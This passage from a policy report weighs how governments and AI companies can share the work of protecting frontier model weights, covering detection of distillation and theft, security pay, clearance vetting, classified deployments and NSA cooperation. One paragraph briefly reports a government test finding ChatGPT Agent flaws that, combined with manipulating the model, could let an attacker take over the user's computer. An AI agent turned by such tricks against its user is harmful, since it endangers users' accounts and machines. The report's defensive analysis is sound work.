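Some of the details are also wrong or badly worded. The agencies dated DeepSeek's copying from late 2024 to mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Outsiders had complained about weak evidence before. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 but presented no proof, and researchers disagreed over whether the timing made the copying possible (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

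The developers probably saw the copying first, at least for the three Chinese firms that Anthropic named, because every question those firms asked went through the developers' own systems. The agencies' first recommendation was that developers improve their detection, which suggests that the agencies couldn't do the job themselves. The order of publication doesn't settle the question, since an agency could have known earlier and kept quiet.

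Governments can still help with copying that is spread over several companies. Each developer sees only its own traffic, and the Chinese firms deliberately divided their requests among many providers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared picking out the unauthorised requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", according to WYSU (2026). He thought developers would do better if they shared information, and that the federal government could help them share it. ASIS International reported that the White House promised in its April memo to tell companies about foreign attempts at copying.

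### A quiet theft of weights

Distilling a model requires querying it repeatedly, whereas a thief who copies its weights needs to succeed only once and may leave few traces. Weight theft also differs from a campaign like SolarWinds, which had so many victims that one of them was likely to notice. If each victim has a 2 per cent chance of noticing an intruder, the chance that at least one notices rises from 2 per cent with a single victim to about 87 per cent with 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A victim that notices can then warn the others.

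A careful developer should do far better than 2 per cent. It knows which file a spy would want and which few programs normally read it, so it can set an alert for anything else that opens the whole file. That is much easier than watching the mailboxes of an entire government department. Google's monitoring caught Linwei Ding, but only about a year and a half after his first uploads, and Ding was an amateur. A trained insider, or a hacker who had learned how the alerts worked, could take the file slowly through an approved program.

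To detect an intrusion by spying on the foreign agency behind it, a government would have to be watching the right people. Few people at the agency would know about the operation, and they would have good reason not to discuss it on a network that the NSA might be reading. But spying on a foreign agency can expose a spy whom years of internal checks have missed. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen in 2000 by paying a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for a file on him.

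The developer is therefore more likely than an intelligence agency to notice a quiet theft in time to stop it. If the developer misses the theft, an agency is probably its best hope of finding out, but the agency would usually learn of it only after the thief had the complete file. A late warning could still give the developer time, before its next model was ready, to learn how the thief got in. The developer would need logs that went back far enough to trace the theft. If it rents its machines, some of those logs belong to the cloud provider, and in 2023 most of Microsoft's customers had not paid for the logs they turned out to need.

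## Security staff: pay, numbers and vetting

Companies can pay far more than agencies can for staff to read alerts, trace intruders and run the machines that hold the weights. But the government has much greater power to investigate its staff before and after it hires them.

### Pay

Most federal security specialists are paid on the General Schedule, the government's ordinary 15-grade pay scale. In 2026 a grade 13 specialist in the Washington area starts at $121,785, and nobody on the scale can earn more than $197,200, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). A USAJOBS advertisement for red team staff, *Information Technology Cybersecurity Specialist (INFOSEC)*, offers grades 13 and 14.

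The Department of Homeland Security has a special pay system for cyber specialists. DHS's *Career Tracks* gives typical starting salaries of $106,700 to $214,500 for experienced technical staff in 2025, plus 10 per cent around Washington. The regulations on eCFR normally cap salaries at the vice president's pay. The secretary can pay up to one and a half times the official rate for cabinet members, or about $380,000, but has to approve each person by name.

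The Defense Department's *Targeted Local Market Supplement for Selected DCIPS Cyber Certified Work Roles* adds 65 to 80 per cent to base pay for intelligence staff in three jobs that mostly involve getting into foreign networks. A grade 13 operator starts at $154,573, about 27 per cent above the ordinary Washington rate. But pay is capped at $197,200, so an operator on the fifth step of grade 14 gets no raise on promotion to grade 15. Pay in the Cyber Excepted Service, a separate system for other Defense cyber staff, follows the ordinary scale, according to a 2025 Defense Department memo.

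Anthropic's job advertisement *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) offers $405,000 to $485,000 for someone with at least eight years' experience to join the team that protects model weights. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* offers $266,000 to $445,000 plus equity (a stake in the company) for similar work. Google's *Senior Security Engineer, Network Security Engineering* (2026) lists a much lower range of $174,000 to $252,000. Google's *Senior Security Engineer, Chrome Product Security* lists the same range and states that it excludes bonuses, equity and benefits.

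| Job | Published yearly pay | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal specialist, Washington, grades 13–15 | $121,785–$197,200 | Pension |
| Homeland Security, technical track, 2025 | $106,700–$214,500 | 10% more around Washington |
| Defense intelligence, certified cyber roles, grades 11–15 | $114,831–$197,200 | Pension |
| Google, senior security engineer | $174,000–$252,000 | Bonus and equity |
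| OpenAI, infrastructure security engineer | $266,000–$445,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic, senior software security engineer | $405,000–$485,000 | Optional matching of donated equity |

The bottom of Anthropic's salary range is more than twice the ordinary federal cap and above the highest salary Homeland Security can pay a named expert. Google's base salaries overlap with the government's, so its pay advantage comes mostly from bonuses and shares, whose value the advertisements don't give. The advertisements are for particular jobs, so they don't show what the average specialist earns.

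Agencies can partly get around the pay caps by hiring contractors, whose employees are not on the federal pay scale. Pay also only roughly indicates how well an organisation is defended. Microsoft could pay engineers more than almost any agency, but Russian spies still got into its systems through a forgotten test account.

### Vacancies, cuts and team sizes

CISA lost about 1,000 people in 2025, more than a third of its staff, according to *Fears Mount That US Federal Cybersecurity Is Stagnating—or Worse*. In November 2025, its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told the remaining staff that about 40 per cent of posts in key areas were vacant. CISA planned to rebuild in 2026, but *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported in June that it was still recovering.

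The NSA's losses are harder to judge because the agency keeps its size secret. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* reports that the administration ordered the NSA to cut 8 per cent of its civilian staff. About 2,000 people had left by December 2025, according to Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). If that was 8 per cent, the NSA had about 25,000 civilians before the cuts. Defense One (2025) cites a Maryland state fact sheet that put the whole workforce at 39,000.

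Nobody has disclosed how many of the people who left the NSA were security specialists. Some took an offer to resign early and keep their pay for several months. Such offers appeal most to people who can easily find another job, so the agency may have lost a larger share of its skill than of its staff. Nextgov's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025) describes other problems that autumn, including unfilled leadership posts and a halt to recruitment for a programme that brought in talented lawyers. The agency has since gained a permanent director, General Joshua Rudd.

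Companies publish even less about their security staff. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security improvement programme. That is close to Maryland's figure for the entire NSA, but it includes engineers who were fixing Microsoft's own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to disclose the current size of their security teams. The best public figure for any of them is the former employee's account of a few dozen people at Anthropic in early 2024, which must be badly out of date.

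The companies don't publish vacancy rates either, so we can't compare theirs with CISA's 40 per cent. Anthropic's advertisement first appeared in February 2026 and was still open in August, but the company may have been using it to hire several people. The advertisement described the team's work as "largely greenfield", meaning that much of the system had yet to be designed. High salaries can attract excellent engineers, but those engineers still need time to build the system.

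### Skills that government trains

Government hackers spend months breaking into foreign networks whose owners are trying to stop them. Few people in industry can legally get this experience, because a company's red team needs the target's permission and must stop when the test ends. Someone who has done this work can tell which defences slow a state attacker down and which are merely annoying, which would be very useful to a company trying to reach RAND's upper security levels.

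Counterintelligence is also mostly a government skill. Officers learn how foreign services choose and approach people, and they can run informants, get warrants for surveillance and follow a suspect for years. Companies concentrate on what employees do with their computers. The job in OpenAI's listing *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response* includes writing rules to detect misuse of access and theft of intellectual property, and working with personnel and legal staff on investigations. This work could catch an engineer who copies unusual files, but it is less likely to reveal that a foreign intelligence officer has befriended the engineer.

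Companies can hire people who already have these skills. One Anthropic job advertisement, with a salary of $300,000 to $320,000, lists a Top Secret clearance as a helpful qualification. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Jeanette Manfra, who praised the Microsoft inquiry on Google's behalf, had been a senior official at CISA.

Some people move from technology companies to government. Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, worked for the Pentagon's research agency and then for Google and Twitter before joining CISA in 2023. But a security engineer who left the Anthropic job above for an ordinary federal post would give up at least half the salary, so government probably loses more people to companies than it gains from them.

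A former NSA hacker who joins a company keeps their skills but loses access to new intelligence, and can't legally share the secrets that would often be most useful. Their knowledge also goes out of date as foreign services change their methods. A company can therefore hire much of the government's expertise, but hiring doesn't give it the government's knowledge of what a particular attacker is doing now.

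### How a clearance works

Nobody can apply for an American security clearance alone. An agency, or a contractor that does secret work, has to sponsor the applicant. The process then runs roughly as follows:

1. The applicant gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire, like those stolen from OPM in 2014.
2. Officials make quick checks of the most useful records. If these look clean, the agency may let the person start work before the full investigation ends.
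3. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), search records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant.
4. Other officials, called adjudicators, weigh the findings against national guidelines. They consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the applicant was honest about it.
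5. If the adjudicators approve, the person becomes eligible to see secrets at that level, but still needs a work-related reason to see any particular one.

Some intelligence agencies add a lie-detector test.

For contractors' staff, the whole clearance process recently averaged 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. Adjudication took longer than the investigation at both levels. Many people can start work much sooner on an early decision, which takes an average of 24 days for high-risk posts, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees federal vetting, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80 per cent of workers don't have to wait for a final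 decision before starting, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A facility that held model weights might also refuse to let staff start before their checks were complete.

The waiting times are uncertain. Until recently the government usually reported only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, which left out the worst delays. GAO found that 86 per cent of the timing data it analysed was inaccurate, a third of it by 20 per cent or more. It also found that waits for Top Secret clearances grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The council's more recent figures show investigations getting faster, but the number of unfinished cases has started to rise again.

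The fees are small for an AI company. From October 2026, an investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs a civilian agency $5,890, and one for a Secret clearance costs $455, according to DCSA (2025). Vetting 1,000 people for Top Secret would therefore cost about $5.9 million. The delay could cost much more. If an engineer earning $405,000 could do no useful work for 243 days, the company would pay about $270,000 in salary for that time. A company would find the engineer other work, but it might have to leave a post on its most sensitive systems empty.

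### How many applicants fail

Agencies formally refuse few applicants for security clearance, at least in the older figures that name individual agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) gives refusal rates for fiscal year 2014 of 9.2 per cent at the NSA, 6.5 per cent at the CIA and 0.1 per cent at the FBI. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post on a job board, gives 6.1 per cent for the NSA and 8.5 per cent for the CIA for the following year, the last in which officials named the agencies.

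The refusal rate gives little idea of how many risky people the system keeps out. According to the official report, agencies counted refusals differently. An agency that drops doubtful candidates earlier in the hiring process will also have few left to refuse, and people with serious problems may never apply. The FBI was therefore probably not ninety times more lenient than the NSA, despite the gap in their refusal rates.

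It also doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done harm. ClearanceJobs found that drug-related refusals in 2025 usually involved people who had hidden their drug use or planned to continue because their state allowed it. Lying to investigators is a reasonable ground for mistrust, but occasional cannabis use is much weaker evidence that someone would steal a model for China.

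### Checks after hiring

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances about every five years. In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) stopped offering these reviews, with a few exceptions, because continuous vetting had largely replaced them. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new. The officials decide whether it matters, and may order further investigation or revoke the clearance. Civilian agencies pay $6.95 a month per person for the service.

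Security officials can now learn of a new arrest within days, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years, but following up takes longer. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the backlog of cases arising from such alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. It graded its progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because of delays in improving the system.

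Contractors account for about 984,000 of the people enrolled. According to ClearanceJobs, their representatives complained to DCSA that they had no reliable estimate of how long a case would take, and that some people with unresolved alerts were still working in trusted positions. A developer whose staff had clearances would have the same problem. It might learn that the government had a concern about an engineer, but not whether it was an unpaid bill or something worse.

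Record checks also miss anything that leaves no record, such as Snowden's disillusionment or the rules that Teixeira broke in front of colleagues.

### What a private employer may ask

The law limits how a company can use an applicant's criminal record. OpenAI says in its advertisement that it will consider qualified applicants who have been arrested or convicted, as California's rules require. It also says that a criminal record could count against someone who would handle confidential information.

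A 2026 job advertisement from the Department of Homeland Security requires a drug test and a review of unpaid debts, taxes and child support. California, by contrast, forbids most employers to ask about past cannabis use, except for jobs that need a federal clearance. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. Employers can run credit checks in many cases, but only if the applicant agrees.

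Companies have more freedom once they have hired someone. They can monitor work computers closely, restrict travel with company devices and move an employee away from sensitive systems without proving misconduct. But without access to intelligence files, an employer may never learn that an applicant's former colleague is a known foreign agent.

The biggest difference is nationality. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can get a clearance. DHS's *Cybersecurity Specialist Job* (2026) advertises an entry-level post open only to citizens and others who owe allegiance to the United States. Anthropic offers to sponsor visas even for the engineers who protect its model weights, though it can't do so in every case. American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. It also protects many permanent residents from rejection for not being citizens, but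 employers can require citizenship if a law or government contract demands it.

A citizens-only rule would exclude a large share of the field. In 2022, 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, according to MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, since many of these researchers have become Americans. But a developer that required clearances for all its research staff would lose many researchers, and some might join Chinese competitors.

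Such a rule would have kept Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, away from Google's chip files, but it would not have stopped Schulte, Snowden, Ames or Hanssen, who were all American citizens with clearances. A developer could limit the damage to its research by requiring clearances only for the few people who can copy the weights. Researchers who need to examine or change the weights directly would be the hardest to accommodate.

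### Does vetting prevent theft?

The most thorough American evidence on spies comes from the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center, where Katherine Herbig's 2017 study collected information on 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. The center's work suggests that very few people join the government intending to spy, and that most who become spies do so later, often because of money, resentment, divided loyalties or a personal crisis. That is a good argument for checking people after they are hired as well as before.

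Herbig's study does not show that the checks work, because it covers people who spied and has no comparison group of similar people who didn't. If a third of known spies had serious debts, that would mean little unless we knew how many of their honest colleagues had them too. Researchers also can't find out whether rejected applicants would have spied, because those applicants never got access to the secrets.

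Known cases are too rare to show reliably whether vetting works. The 209 cases amount to about three a year, or one a year for every 1.3 million cleared people if the cleared population had always been four million. This rate is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the population changed and some of the spies had no clearance. If a new vetting system halved the true rate, the number of known cases over five years might fall from 15 to 8, but chance would produce a drop at least that large about one time in ten even if the system had no effect.

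Better detection can also raise the number of known cases, as it can with breach totals, by exposing spies who joined long ago. Comparing agencies with companies is just as hard, because a company may quietly dismiss a thief whom an agency would prosecute, and an engineer who takes files to a start-up poses a different kind of threat from an agent working for a foreign state.

Because spies are rare, screening is also unfair to honest people. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, worked through an example of lie-detector tests on 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A more lenient test would fail only about 40 innocent people, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The council concluded that the tests were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in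 screening employees.

Vetted workplaces still break security rules fairly often. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA recorded more than 800 security violations at cleared contractors' sites in fiscal year 2025. These violations don't necessarily involve theft, and the total doesn't show whether uncleared companies would have done worse.

The case for vetting therefore rests mostly on plausibility. Refusing access to someone with hidden ties to a foreign intelligence service must reduce the risk from that person, and only the government is likely to know about such ties. But intelligence services can respond by recruiting someone who has already passed, so a developer with fully cleared staff would still need to prevent any engineer from copying the weights alone.

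## Arrangements in which government and companies share the work

A partnership can combine the government's exclusive power to grant security clearances with Anthropic's salaries, which no agency can match. American companies and intelligence agencies have worked together for years, mostly to investigate attacks or to give the government better technology. They have only recently begun working together to protect AI developers.

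### Google and the NSA in 2010

The Washington Post reported that Google contacted the NSA immediately after Operation Aurora, the Chinese break-in Google discovered in December 2009. According to The Wall Street Journal, the NSA's top lawyer drafted a research agreement within 24 hours of Google's public announcement that let the agency examine some of the data from the intrusion. EPIC, an American privacy group that later sued the NSA over the matter, summarises both reports.

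Google had records of what the intruders did on its network, and the NSA could compare those records with attacks on other victims and with messages it had intercepted abroad. Google could have learned a good deal from such an agreement about who was attacking it and how, but neither side has disclosed what the NSA found or whether Google used it.

For *Google to Partner with NSA for Cyber-Security*, Prince (2010) asked the NSA and Google about their agreement. The NSA did not reply, and Google declined to comment. EPIC then requested the NSA's records, including any on whether the agency had influenced Gmail's use of encryption. Google had begun encrypting all Gmail traffic by default the day after it announced the attack, about seven months after a group of researchers urged it to. The NSA refused to confirm or deny having any such records, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal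 in May 2012.

The arrangement may have been fairly ordinary. In its court filing, the NSA (2010) said it worked with "a broad range of commercial partners" on security. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said it was not unusual for people to ask the agency to look at their code, according to IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals.

Google's request for help is good evidence that even a firm with excellent engineers thought the state knew something useful about its attackers. Google designed its new defences itself, so the request is poor evidence that the help worked. In 2013 Google also learned that the NSA, which was supposed to be helping it, had been spying on it by copying data from its private cables.

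### Clouds built for intelligence agencies

In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a contract worth up to $600 million to build a cloud for the American intelligence agencies, and the service opened the following year. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM to compete for a much larger programme. The agencies had their own data centres but couldn't improve their software as fast as Amazon did. Amazon had no authority to clear staff or to connect its machines to a classified network. Under these arrangements the companies do the engineering, and the government sets the security rules, grants the clearances and provides approved sites.

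An intelligence cloud runs much of the same software as the provider's public cloud, but several barriers separate the two:

- The machines stand in buildings that meet the government's rules for secret material, and they connect only to classified networks.
- The staff who run them have clearances.
- The cloud has its own accounts and cryptographic keys, so a key stolen from the public cloud, like the one Microsoft lost, should open nothing inside.
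- Software and data enter through controlled transfer points that inspect them, and the provider's ordinary engineers can't log in from outside to fix a fault.

Updates remain a weakness because they come from the company and could carry a backdoor, as SolarWinds' did. On an isolated system, a backdoor would be much less useful to an attacker because it couldn't easily receive commands or send files out, but it could still sabotage the system.

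The government inspects these clouds before approving them but doesn't publish the results. Sean Roche, a senior CIA official, said in 2018 that the cloud even at its weakest was more secure than the older systems. He was speaking at an Amazon conference about a service his own agency had chosen. No outsider is publicly known to have broken into one of the top secret clouds, though the government would probably classify any break-in.

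The known failures have been in government clouds for unclassified data. In 2023 a security researcher found a Pentagon email server on Microsoft's government cloud that anyone could read without a password. It had been exposed for about two weeks and held messages from the military's special operations command. Someone had probably set up the server incorrectly, a mistake that better engineering at Microsoft would not necessarily have prevented.

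In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, described a worse failure. For nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Pentagon rules restricted who could handle the data, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts", Americans with clearances who entered the engineers' commands for them. Many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. A former Pentagon chief information officer told ProPublica that he probably should have known about the practice. Within days of the article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work.

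There is no public evidence that the engineers in China stole anything. But the escorts met the government's vetting rule without providing the protection the rule was meant to give, and for years neither side corrected this. A partnership to protect model weights could fail in the same way if the company assumed that clearances had dealt with the risk from insiders and the government assumed that the company was checking the work.

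### Frontier models on classified machines

Some frontier model weights are already on isolated government systems. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a top secret cloud with no internet connection, after 18 months of work. The model could read files but not learn from them, so secrets did not accumulate in it. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o, within two weeks.

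The best-documented delivery was to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI announced in January, in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. It promised to carefully review how the laboratories used the model in nuclear security work, and to provide advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

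The weights of the o3 model arrived that May. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado, that the machine had moved to a classified network, and that researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) also confirms the installation. Of these three sources, only Vox mentions the briefcases.

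According to Vox, Venado moved to the classified network in August, so the weights would have been on the machine for about three months by then. The weights were probably not exposed to the internet during that time, because the laboratory's supercomputers are a closed system. Venado's users type questions from their own computers and get answers back, much as ChatGPT's customers do, so they don't need the weight file. Sharing the machine among three laboratories therefore adds many users but far fewer people who could copy the model.

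The laboratory couldn't have built o3, and OpenAI had no nuclear weapons data or classified supercomputer. But the delivery was meant to let weapons scientists use the model, and OpenAI kept its own copies, which a thief could still steal. Although the delivery doesn't show how well the site would resist a spy, it does show that a government site can run a frontier model without a connection to its developer. This fits RAND's view that engineers could build highly secure facilities for finished models.

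An armed escort protects the drives from robbery on the road. Encryption would matter more if someone lost or stole a briefcase, but none of these accounts mentions it. Los Alamos has lost track of portable storage before. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault there and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. In 2006, police on a drug raid found classified documents from the laboratory in the home of a contractor's former employee.

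The move to a classified network also cut off several research projects that had been using Venado. The laboratory planned two new supercomputers partly for this reason, one for weapons research and one for less secret work.

### Early access for government evaluators

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for risks to national security. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release. It already had similar arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations.

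The government contributes classified knowledge to these tests. A company can check whether its model knows chemistry, but it can't easily check whether an answer would help someone build a weapon if the relevant facts are classified. The government needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Such tests can also find ordinary security flaws. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them with a trick on the AI model to take control of the computer the agent was using. CAISI saw this danger, but OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker. The company fixed them within one working day. The flaws threatened users' accounts, not OpenAI's weights.

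How much an evaluation adds to the risk of theft depends on whether the evaluators receive a copy of the weights. If they send questions to a model on the developer's machines, the government has no copy to lose. NIST's notice doesn't specify which method the evaluators use, but it says the agreements support testing in classified environments. A classified network can't simply connect to a company's servers, so such a test would probably need a copy inside the network. The version without safeguards adds less danger than it might seem to, because a thief with the weights can usually train the safeguards away cheaply.

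President Trump extended this approach in June 2026 with an order that created a 30-day review period for frontier models. The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders couldn't check what it required evaluators to do with a model after a test.

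The NSA has a central part in the new scheme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part. Giving the NSA access would bring in some of the government's best hackers, but it would also put the most advanced models within reach of an agency that lost its own hacking tools.

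### The NSA's statement of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the NSA announced that it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which it said "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency wrote that its help would let the companies develop their technology securely and at full speed.

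This is the clearest official confirmation that the NSA is helping to protect frontier developers, and the agency was much more open than it had been about Google. But it didn't name a company, a service or a result, so the statement could describe anything from occasional briefings to NSA staff searching a developer's network for intruders.

The agency was also answering criticism. Two days earlier, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei wasn't sure that all three had paused, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they had.

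Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering lasting rules. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), researchers would need clearances for sensitive work on cryptography with AI, companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see important discoveries first. The agency denied that it was slowing technology down, which is hard to reconcile with a requested pause unless the agency meant progress in AI as a whole.

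The pause may have reduced the risk of theft, since a spy can't steal a result that nobody has produced. It does much less to stop a rival from finding the same result independently, as American academics did with the mathematics that GCHQ had kept secret. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security. Defenders also need to know which encryption is weak before they can replace it.

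### Help that requires no copy

Agencies can help companies without holding their secrets. The NSA offers free security services to firms with Pentagon contracts. One service checks the internet addresses a firm's computers try to reach and blocks those the agency believes are malicious. Several frontier developers have Pentagon contracts and may already qualify.

The Cipher Brief's article recommended another model, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, which the Department of Energy set up for electricity companies. It works roughly as follows:

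1. A company that joins installs a device that records the traffic entering and leaving its network.
2. The device sends the records to a government laboratory.
3. Analysts there compare them with intelligence, some of it classified, about foreign hackers.
4. The laboratory warns the company if something matches, and can alert other members without naming the first.

A power company couldn't do the third step alone, and an intelligence agency couldn't lawfully collect the records without the company's consent. A similar programme for AI developers could detect a known state hacking group without giving the government any weight files. It would be much less likely to detect an employee copying files inside the building, or a group using addresses no agency had seen before.

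The developer would still have to share sensitive traffic records, which can show who its customers are and when it starts a large training run. These records would be worth stealing, but they are far less valuable than the weights, and the company could remove some details before sending them.

### What partnership costs

The risk from extra copies of the weights is the easiest drawback of sharing to calculate. In the earlier example with three routes to theft, a partner's vetting and warnings cut the yearly risk from 27.1 to 18.8 per cent. Suppose the government then kept copies at several sites, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of theft. Ten copies would bring the total risk to about 26.5 per cent, and an eleventh would raise it above the 27.1 per cent the company faced alone.

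Each copy also needs administrators, repair staff and inspectors, some of whom will be contractors. Losing an old copy usually does less harm. OpenAI had released o3 to the public about a month before the delivery to Los Alamos, and the company has since released much stronger models. An unreleased model sent to evaluators, however, is most valuable on the day it arrives.

The effect of delay is harder to estimate. Microsoft's installation of GPT-4 took 18 months of work, but it was a first attempt, and later ones should be quicker. Even so, a 30-day review takes up a third of the useful life of a model that will be replaced in three months, unless the developer runs the review alongside its own testing. A voluntary scheme also can't guarantee that competitors will accept the same delay.

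The NSA's job of protecting American systems also conflicts with its job of breaking into foreign ones, because both often use the same software. According to The Washington Post, the agency used its EternalBlue tool to exploit a Windows flaw for more than five years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. An AI developer might likewise receive the NSA's warnings about Chinese hackers while running software with a flaw that the agency was keeping secret for its own use.

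The NSA does report many flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious weakness in how Windows checks digital signatures, and took public credit for doing so. Officials from several departments now meet to decide which flaws to disclose, and the NSA has claimed that it discloses more than 90 per cent of those it finds. That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because the few flaws the NSA keeps secret are probably the most useful for breaking into computers.

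Cryptography has a longer history of the same conflict. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the American standard, with advice from the NSA. The final design resisted a method of attack that academics did not discover until around 1990. But the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. A rule giving the agency the first look at new discoveries would put it in a similar position. It could use that head start to protect American systems before criminals learned of a weakness, or to read foreign messages for as long as nobody else knew.

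Political disputes that have little to do with protecting weights can interrupt a partnership. Anthropic resisted Pentagon demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The dispute led to several lawsuits. Seven other firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

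Anthropic's Claude may until then have been the only AI tool allowed on the Pentagon's own classified systems. The Washington Examiner wrote that it was the only one allowed in classified settings, but that can't be true of the whole government, because o3 was already running on a classified network at Los Alamos. If Claude was the only one on the Pentagon's systems, the Pentagon fell out with the company that had the most experience of protecting a model there.

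A developer that relied on the government for vetting and warnings could lose both in such a quarrel, while foreign spies remained just as interested in the developer. It might also hesitate to report a breach to officials who could use the news against it. VandeHei reported that the administration had quietly rejected or pulled back several models, although the review scheme gives it no formal power to do so. A company that fears such treatment has a reason to share less with the government.

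### Who can close each route

RAND's list of 38 attack methods covers computers, people, buildings and suppliers, and neither government nor companies are well placed to deal with all of them. The table groups the main ways an attacker could reach a frontier developer's weights. The choice of which side is better placed to deal with each group is a judgement based on the two sides' powers, skills and record, and some of the choices are close.

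| Route to the weights | Side better placed to close it | What the other side can add |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords or forged logins | Company, which designs and runs the login system | Warnings about accounts a foreign group has taken over |
| Old or badly configured systems | Company | Independent tests and inspections |
| Zero-days in common software | Company and its suppliers, which can add layers and write fixes | The NSA can disclose flaws it knows about |
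| Slow copying through an approved program | Company, which can limit and count outgoing data | Intelligence on how foreign groups hide their traffic |
| An employee working for a foreign service | State, which can check intelligence files and investigate | The company can stop anyone from copying the file alone |
| Threats against an employee's family abroad | Company, by dividing powers among several people | Protection and advice from the FBI |
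| Tampering with chips or other equipment | Neither alone | The state can trace foreign interference, and the company can inspect parts and change suppliers |
| Armed or secret entry to a data centre | State, for an attack beyond what private guards can handle | The company provides walls, guards and encrypted drives |
| Theft of a copy held by a partner | Whoever holds the copy | The developer can refuse to provide one or ask for its deletion |

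The company, or the cloud provider whose machines it rents, is better placed than the state to defend most of the digital routes. The state is better mainly at investigating people and using force. Its intelligence helps with nearly every route, but usually as a warning that the company still has to act on.

Sharing the work is least satisfactory for hardware. An intelligence service could alter a chip before the developer receives it, and inspecting every chip in a large data centre is impractical. The government may learn of the operation through its own spies. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, which gives them more control, but they still depend on factories abroad.

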